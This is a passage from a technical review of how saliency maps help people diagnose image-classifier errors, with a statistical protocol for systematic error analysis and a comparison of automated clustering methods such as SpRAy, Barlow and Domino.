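With the selected attention map, people recognised 11 percentage points more of the classifier's failures, partly because they became more suspicious overall. With the human-like map, they recognised about 6 points more without becoming less accurate when the classifier was right, so the improvement didn't come only from trusting it less. The abstract describes the benefit as 30%, but overall accuracy rose by about 3 points.

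No group saw an error map alone, or the new attention maps without one, so the study can't show how much the error map contributed. Ray and colleagues report that the failure predictor was about 70% accurate, whereas people who saw maps made from it reached 60%. Showing people the predictor's estimate as a number might have helped more than showing it as a heatmap, and a future test should include that condition.

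### Why the results differ

Some of the variation comes from how easily people can judge the image for themselves. Without any aid, participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study rejected 61% of wrong ImageNet labels but only 42% of wrong dog breeds. People don't need a map if they can see that a bird has the wrong colours for a lorikeet, and highlighting a dog's body won't help them if they can't tell two similar breeds apart. Nguyen and colleagues note that heatmaps often highlight just the main object whether or not the label is right.

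Nearest examples give people something to compare with the image, which may be why they worked better than Grad-CAM on ImageNet. But for a misclassified dog, the examples often came from a breed almost identical to the true one, so they made the wrong label look more convincing.

Experience with the methods did not obviously help either. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were correct 68.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for lay participants who used it. The six who used nearest examples were correct 76.7% of the time. Five people are too few to show that experts do worse with Grad-CAM, but these experts understood how a heatmap is made and still made many mistakes. The clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues knew the subject but not necessarily the method. A radiologist trained to read heatmaps might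 do better than either group.

Maps that locate the object more accurately do not seem to help people much in spotting errors. For correctly classified ImageNet photographs, Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of only 0.15 to 0.22 between three localization scores of a Grad-CAM map and the accuracy of the people who used it. The correlations were negligible for Grad-CAM on images of dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both sets of images. Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a Grad-CAM map covered the object and how much people trusted the prediction. The localization benchmarks that researchers usually use to rank these methods are therefore a poor guide to which map will help someone catch a mistake.

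## How to design a systematic error analysis

People who see one map at a time rarely catch a wrong prediction. It is easier to take several hundred known errors and check whether their maps share a feature that is less common when the network is right. The protocol below combines safeguards that different studies have used separately. Its running example is a network that labels some dogs as cats.

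### Settle the question and the statistic first

A useful question makes a specific comparison, such as whether the evidence for the winning class lies outside the animal more often when the network calls a dog a cat than when its prediction is correct. Data can give that question a single answer, whereas "Why does the network call dogs cats?" could have a different answer for every image.

The next step is to choose a measurement that addresses the question. Here the analyst could subtract the rival class's map from the winning class's map, then measure what share of the positive values falls outside an outline of the animal. If the share is above one half, the image counts as background-focused. The analyst should write down the cut-off, the source of the outline and the planned comparison before drawing any maps.

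These choices can decide the result. When Chapagai and colleagues pooled all the findings that DenseNet had flagged, the median concentration of its maps on the chest was almost the same at Stanford as at the NIH (a change of −0.010). Pooling hid a fall in concentration for five of six individual findings. They reported both results, but a researcher who chose between them afterwards could have claimed either that the maps were stable or that they had shifted.

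### Decide which errors to inspect, and how many

If the network made only a few hundred errors, the analyst can inspect them all. Otherwise, the best approach is to draw a random sample of errors from each combination of true and predicted class. A simple random sample of all errors would contain mainly the most common confusions and might miss the rare ones.

When an analyst inspects the same number of errors from each pair of confused classes, the results need to be weighted by each pair's share of all errors. Suppose 900 errors are dogs labelled as cats and 100 are dogs labelled as foxes, and the analyst inspects 50 of each. If the maps focus on the background in 10% of the first sample and 60% of the second, the plain average is 35%. But the first pair accounts for 90% of the errors, so the overall rate is about 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%.

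The sample size limits which kinds of failure the analyst is likely to see at all. If a failure type makes up a share p of all errors, the chance that a random sample of n errors contains at least one example is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Errors inspected | Type makes up 20% of errors | Type makes up 5% | Type makes up 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 59% | 18.5% | 4% |
| **20** | 99% | 64% | 18% |
| **59** | over 99.9% | 95% | 45% |
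| **299** | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Selvaraju and colleagues printed four ordinary ImageNet errors. Even if they had drawn those four at random, they would probably have missed a failure type that caused one error in 20. An analyst needs 59 randomly drawn errors for a 95% chance of seeing such a type at least once. Because a single example is easy to dismiss as an oddity, the analyst may want at least three, which takes 124 errors for the same chance.

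Estimating how common an error type is takes more images than spotting it. If 30 of 100 sampled errors are background-focused, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 21% to 39%.

### Add correct predictions for comparison

A figure of 30% sounds like a diagnosis, but it means little until the analyst knows how often correct predictions have the same kind of map. Suppose 25 of 100 correct cases are also background-focused. The difference is 5 percentage points, and its standard error is:

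√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.063

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −7 to +17 points. The data are therefore compatible with background focus being anywhere from somewhat less common to much more common in errors. If the true rates were 30% and 25%, the analyst would need about 1,250 images in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 45% and 25%, about 90 in each group would be enough, so a study of this size can find large causes of error but not small ones.

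The correct cases should resemble the errors in class and confidence. Otherwise, a difference between the maps might only reflect the network's lower confidence in its wrong answers, as may have happened with the eight retinal scans that Sherifi and colleagues mapped. For a dog that the network labelled a cat with a probability of 0.6, one matched case is a dog that it labelled correctly with a probability between 0.55 and 0.65. This comparison shows what was unusual about the dogs it got wrong. A comparison with correctly labelled cats of similar probability shows whether the evidence for "cat" was unusual.

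Matching in pairs can also make the comparison more precise. Suppose both images are background-focused in 15 of the 100 pairs, only the misclassified image in 15, only the correctly classified image in 10, and neither in 60. The totals are still 30 errors and 25 correct cases, but the pairs that agree no longer add noise to the difference, so the interval narrows to about −5 to +15 points.

### Draw the maps and hide the answers

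For each error, the analyst needs the predicted-class map, the true-class map and the difference between them. In a correct case, the predicted and true classes are the same, so the analyst compares that class with the most probable wrong class. In a study of one class pair, such as dogs and cats, the other class in the pair is a better choice because every difference map then compares the same two classes.

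A second mapping method helps only if it works differently from the first. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same positive evidence at the last convolutional layer of a pooling network, so their agreement there doesn't confirm the result. Occlusion is a better choice because it can directly measure how covering a patch changes the cat score's lead over the dog score.

The analyst should also run the weight-randomization test described earlier. When Chapagai and colleagues applied it to DenseNet's final layer, the average rank correlation between maps made before and after randomization was only 0.030. The analyst can also include some maps from the randomized network among those that people label. If the labellers call 25% of these background-focused, a rate of 30% among the classifier's errors is weak evidence that it relies on background.

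Software can compute the share of evidence that falls outside an object's outline, but only people can decide whether a highlighted patch is a look-alike part or another object. At least two coders should label each map independently, using written definitions of the error types described earlier. They should see the images in random order, without class names, probabilities or any sign of which predictions were wrong, because coders who have this information can find a plausible explanation for almost any map.

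Coders will still disagree. Suppose each of two coders calls 30 of 100 maps background-focused, and they give the same answer on 80 maps. If they had labelled the maps independently at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

This is only moderate agreement. Researchers can improve it by first trying the definitions on a separate set of images and rewriting any definitions that coders disagree about. During the main study, a third coder, who also doesn't know which predictions were wrong, can settle disagreements.

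It also helps to compare the maps with human performance. On 520 X-ray findings from Stanford, the peak of DenseNet's Grad-CAM map lay inside the reference area 57.5% of the time. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit that area 88.8% of the time, so even a perfect map might not reach 100%.

### Test the proposed cause by changing the image

Suppose the errors do turn out to be background-focused more often. This is still only a correlation. To test whether the background tipped the decision, the analyst masks the highlighted region, runs the network again and measures how much of the wrong class's lead disappears:

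effect = (z_cat − z_dog before masking) − (z_cat − z_dog after masking)

The cat score alone would be misleading because masking a region often lowers both scores. The analyst then masks random regions of the same size and shape in the same images. If masking the highlighted regions corrects 30 of 100 errors and masking random regions corrects 12, only the 18 additional corrections support the proposed cause.

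Levin and colleagues used two such controls in their filter experiment, switching off random filters in one and the least salient filters in the other. Switching off the least salient filters had no effect on confidence in the wrong class, but it still corrected a fair number of errors. Two classes were probably nearly tied on those images, so almost any disturbance could change the answer.

When a region is masked with a grey rectangle, the network may respond to the rectangle's unnatural edges instead of to the missing content. Blurring the region is gentler, but Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, warn that simple edits of this kind often work poorly with large modern classifiers. The analyst can fill the region in several ways, such as with its average colour, a blur and a patch of background from another photograph,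 and trust only effects that appear with all of them. Applying the same masks to the matched correct cases shows how much masking disrupts the classifier in general.

Adding the suspected cue to other images is a good complement to removing it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports both tests on an older type of image classifier, which used Fisher vectors instead of a neural network. Its heatmaps for "horse" often highlighted a source tag in the corner of the photograph. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Together, these results are hard to explain unless the classifier relied on the tag.

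Generative models can make more natural edits. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which edits an image just enough to change the classifier's prediction. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, the edit has exposed a feature that the classifier shouldn't be using. Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a second network trained on balanced data. They added the edited images to the training data and found this the most consistently effective of the five correction methods they compared. When the method is used for diagnosis, the image generator may alter a second feature along with the intended one, because it learns from the same biased data as the classifier.

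If several errors share a cause, repairing one should help repair the others. Levin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small number of salient filters on a single misclassified image. This also corrected some of the other misclassified images with similar salient filters. Those images mostly involved the same two classes as the first. When the first image was a Great Pyrenees labelled as a kuvasz, another large white dog, the others showed the same confusion or its reverse.

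### Confirm the result on images nobody has inspected

An analyst who searches a set of errors for patterns will find some that exist only in that set. The remedy is to divide the images before looking at any maps, then use one part to find patterns and the other to test them. The definition of the pattern, the cut-off and the masking procedure must be final before the analyst opens the second part.

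Related images have to stay on the same side of this split, or a pattern peculiar to one patient could seem to generalise. Chapagai and colleagues therefore divided the NIH test set by patient instead of by X-ray. If the aim is to warn of new errors, the map measurement must also predict errors in the held-out images better than confidence alone does.

### Finding patterns across thousands of maps

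Human coders can handle a few hundred maps, but detecting a cause that affects one error in 100 may require thousands. Several methods group large collections of maps automatically, so people only have to inspect the groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps. Its input is a heatmap for every image of a class, which they made with layer-wise relevance propagation. The software shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and links each one to those most like it. A standard measure of the similarity between heatmaps h_i and h_j is:

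s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity between two heatmaps is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge, at a rate that σ controls. Spectral clustering treats these similarities as links and looks for groups with many strong links within them and few between them. It computes a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the links. If the first four are close to zero and the fifth is much larger, the heatmaps probably form four well-separated groups. A person then examines the resulting handful of clusters.

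SpRAy found four clusters for the horse classifier. One showed the horse and rider, one hurdles and other riding equipment, and two the source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. SpRAy also found a neural network fault that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square, because the padding on aeroplane pictures was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

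An analyst could use SpRAy, which is not specific to errors, to cluster the pooled difference maps of errors and matched correct cases. If the sample contains equal numbers of both, a cluster with 40 errors and 10 correct cases is worth examining.

Hinns and Martens point out that SpRAy groups heatmaps mainly by position, so a watermark that appears in different places would produce several clusters instead of one. In the horse results, for example, the tag formed separate clusters in portrait and landscape pictures. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a two-dimensional plot, where a person can spot clusters that the eigenvalues don't clearly separate.

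Clustering works best for simple, common cues. When half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits were red, Delzer and Bender got two clear clusters, one for colour and one for shape. Most of their other tests were harder, with only eight training images for each rare combination of class and cue. Clusters were less distinct when the cue was a person's gender, which affects many parts of a face. For some datasets, they found acceptable clusters only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have done the same.

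Hinns and Martens's own method, Segment Attribution Tables, groups the evidence by what it lies on. The input is a heatmap of any kind, together with named outlines such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark" from a segmentation network. For each segment, the software averages the heatmap values A over the segment's Z pixels:

mean attribution = (1/Z) × Σ A(x, y), summed over the pixels in the segment

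It then takes the absolute value, ranks the segments within each image and combines the results across many images. The output is a table showing which named parts influence the classifier most, wherever they appear.

To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The watermark stood out clearly in the tables once it was on 15% of the zebra training images. At 25%, accuracy on test images with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The tables could therefore reveal a growing dependence on the watermark before accuracy did.

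However, Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of 12 segments themselves. An analyst who didn't suspect a watermark might leave it off, and the table would then have no row for it. The result also depends on whether the segmentation network finds each part. For error analysis, it would be better to keep the signs of the values, because without them a segment that strongly favoured "cat" gets the same rank as one that strongly favoured "dog".

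Barlow, the method introduced in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), starts from the errors instead of the heatmaps. It runs each image through a second network, trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because people find such a network's features easier to interpret. It then analyzes these features together with a record of which images the original classifier got wrong.

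Barlow then takes one class at a time. It can group images by true label, which helps to explain why the classifier misses purses, or by predicted label, which helps to explain its false alarms. From each group it selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether a prediction is wrong. A decision tree of at most three levels uses them to divide the images into clusters, and Barlow scores each cluster by two numbers:

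error rate = errors in the cluster / images in the cluster

error coverage = errors in the cluster / errors in the whole group

A good cluster has a high error rate and contains a large share of the model's errors. A cluster of three misclassified images has an error rate of 100% but contains almost none of the total errors. Barlow outputs short rules that describe clusters, such as "purses with a low value for this feature". To show what the feature means, it displays the images that activate the feature most, heatmaps of where it is active, and versions of the images that exaggerate it.

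A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 31% of the purses in the ImageNet training set. Barlow found a cluster in which a feature, apparently a visible buckle, was weak. The classifier got 42% of this cluster wrong, and the cluster contained 64% of all the purse errors (its error coverage). These figures imply that the cluster held about 47% of the purse images and that the error rate for the rest was 21%, so the classifier was wrong twice as often when the feature was weak. For images labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback", the error rate rose from 21% to 32% when the dog-collar feature was weak.

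Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each tried the method on two groups of images. All of them could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could describe them for both. They most often proposed collecting more varied training images. But the features come from a different network, so a cluster shows which images the classifier gets wrong, not necessarily what it responded to. To test whether the classifier relies on a purse's buckle, for example, someone would still have to remove the buckle from correctly classified purses and see whether the predictions changed.

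*Domino* (2022) also searches for slices, which are groups of similar images on which a classifier does unusually badly. It represents the images with a model that links pictures and text, then fits a clustering model that takes the classifier's errors into account. It outputs the slices with short text descriptions. Domino needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works on commercial systems whose internals are secret. It outperformed earlier slice-discovery methods in its developers' own evaluation framework, but they left for future work the question of whether the descriptions help people fix a classifier. They also report that Domino still has difficulty with slices on which the classifier does only slightly worse.

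In *Fibres of Failure*, Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018) group images by a network's internal activity. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, then flipped a quarter of the pixels in each test image, which cut the network's accuracy from 99% to 40%. Their method divides the images into overlapping bands, based partly on the probability the network gave the true digit, and clusters the images in each band by their activations. It then links clusters that share images. In the resulting graph, tightly connected regions with low accuracy are candidate failure modes.

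The method found 39 groups. Three concerned the digit 5, which the network tended to classify as an 8. In these groups, the activations that normally detect a 5 were often absent, while others responded to places where noise had closed the digit's loops.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to recognise each failure mode and override the network's prediction. Accuracy on newly corrupted images rose from 41% to 60%. But they had made those images by adding fresh noise to the same handwritten digits, so the test doesn't show how well the correction would work on new handwriting.

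The choice of method depends largely on what information is available.

| Method | Groups images by | Needs from the classifier | Needs reference labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SpRAy** | Shape and position of the heatmap | Heatmaps | No |
| **Segment Attribution Tables** | Named parts under the heatmap | Heatmaps | No |
| **Barlow** | Features from a second network | Predictions | Yes |
| **Domino** | Image content and errors | Predictions | Yes |
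| **Fibres of Failure** | Internal activity and prediction error | Activations and probabilities | Yes |

### Wrong labels and chance findings

A small number of wrong labels can spoil an error analysis, because mislabelled images are concentrated among the apparent errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels (2%) are wrong and the network disagrees with the label on 50 images. If the network predicts the true class for all 20 mislabelled images, then 20 of the 50 apparent errors (40%) are labelling errors.

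Experts should therefore check the labels of both the errors and the matched correct cases without seeing the predictions. Removing doubtful images only from the errors would make the two groups differ for reasons unrelated to the network. Hinns and Martens discarded mislabelled and ambiguous photographs before choosing 100 for each ImageNet class. That makes sense for showing how a network recognises a typical Chihuahua, but ambiguous images may be a large share of the errors an analyst wants to explain.

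Automatic searches make chance findings more likely. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests on patterns unrelated to errors, each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Searches like Barlow's are especially prone to this because they compare many features and keep the best split.

Chapagai and colleagues used the Holm correction when they compared maps of several findings. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. It tests the smallest against 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next against 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the first passes because it is below 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.017. The second fails because it is above 0.05 / 2 = 0.025, so only the first counts as significant. Without the correction, all three would have counted as significant.

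The correction works only if the analyst counts every test, including those that produced no finding. Hartley and colleagues, for example, fixed some errors by blanking out regions. The share of errors fixed was more than three times as high when they counted a success with any of their settings as when they counted only successes with the best single setting.

### What a paper should report

A paper that uses maps to explain errors should include:

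- the number of errors for every pair of true and predicted class;
- the question, the statistic and the cut-offs, and which of them the researchers fixed before seeing any maps;
- how they chose the errors and the correct cases, and how many images they excluded and why;
- the network's final layers, the layer they mapped, and whether they removed negative values or rescaled the maps;
- the predicted-class, true-class and difference maps for each error shown, with both class scores;
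- the rule for choosing the printed examples, such as the one Chapagai and colleagues used for a correct flag, which was to take the image whose map measurement was closest to the median;
- what the coders knew, and how often they agreed before discussing their answers;
- results for errors, correct cases and the randomized network side by side, with intervals;
- the effect of masking the suspected region and random regions, for each kind of fill;
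- every pattern the researchers tested, and how the successful ones did on held-out images;
- for any claim to detect errors, the result for confidence alone;
- a link to the maps of all the sampled images, so that readers can look for counterexamples.
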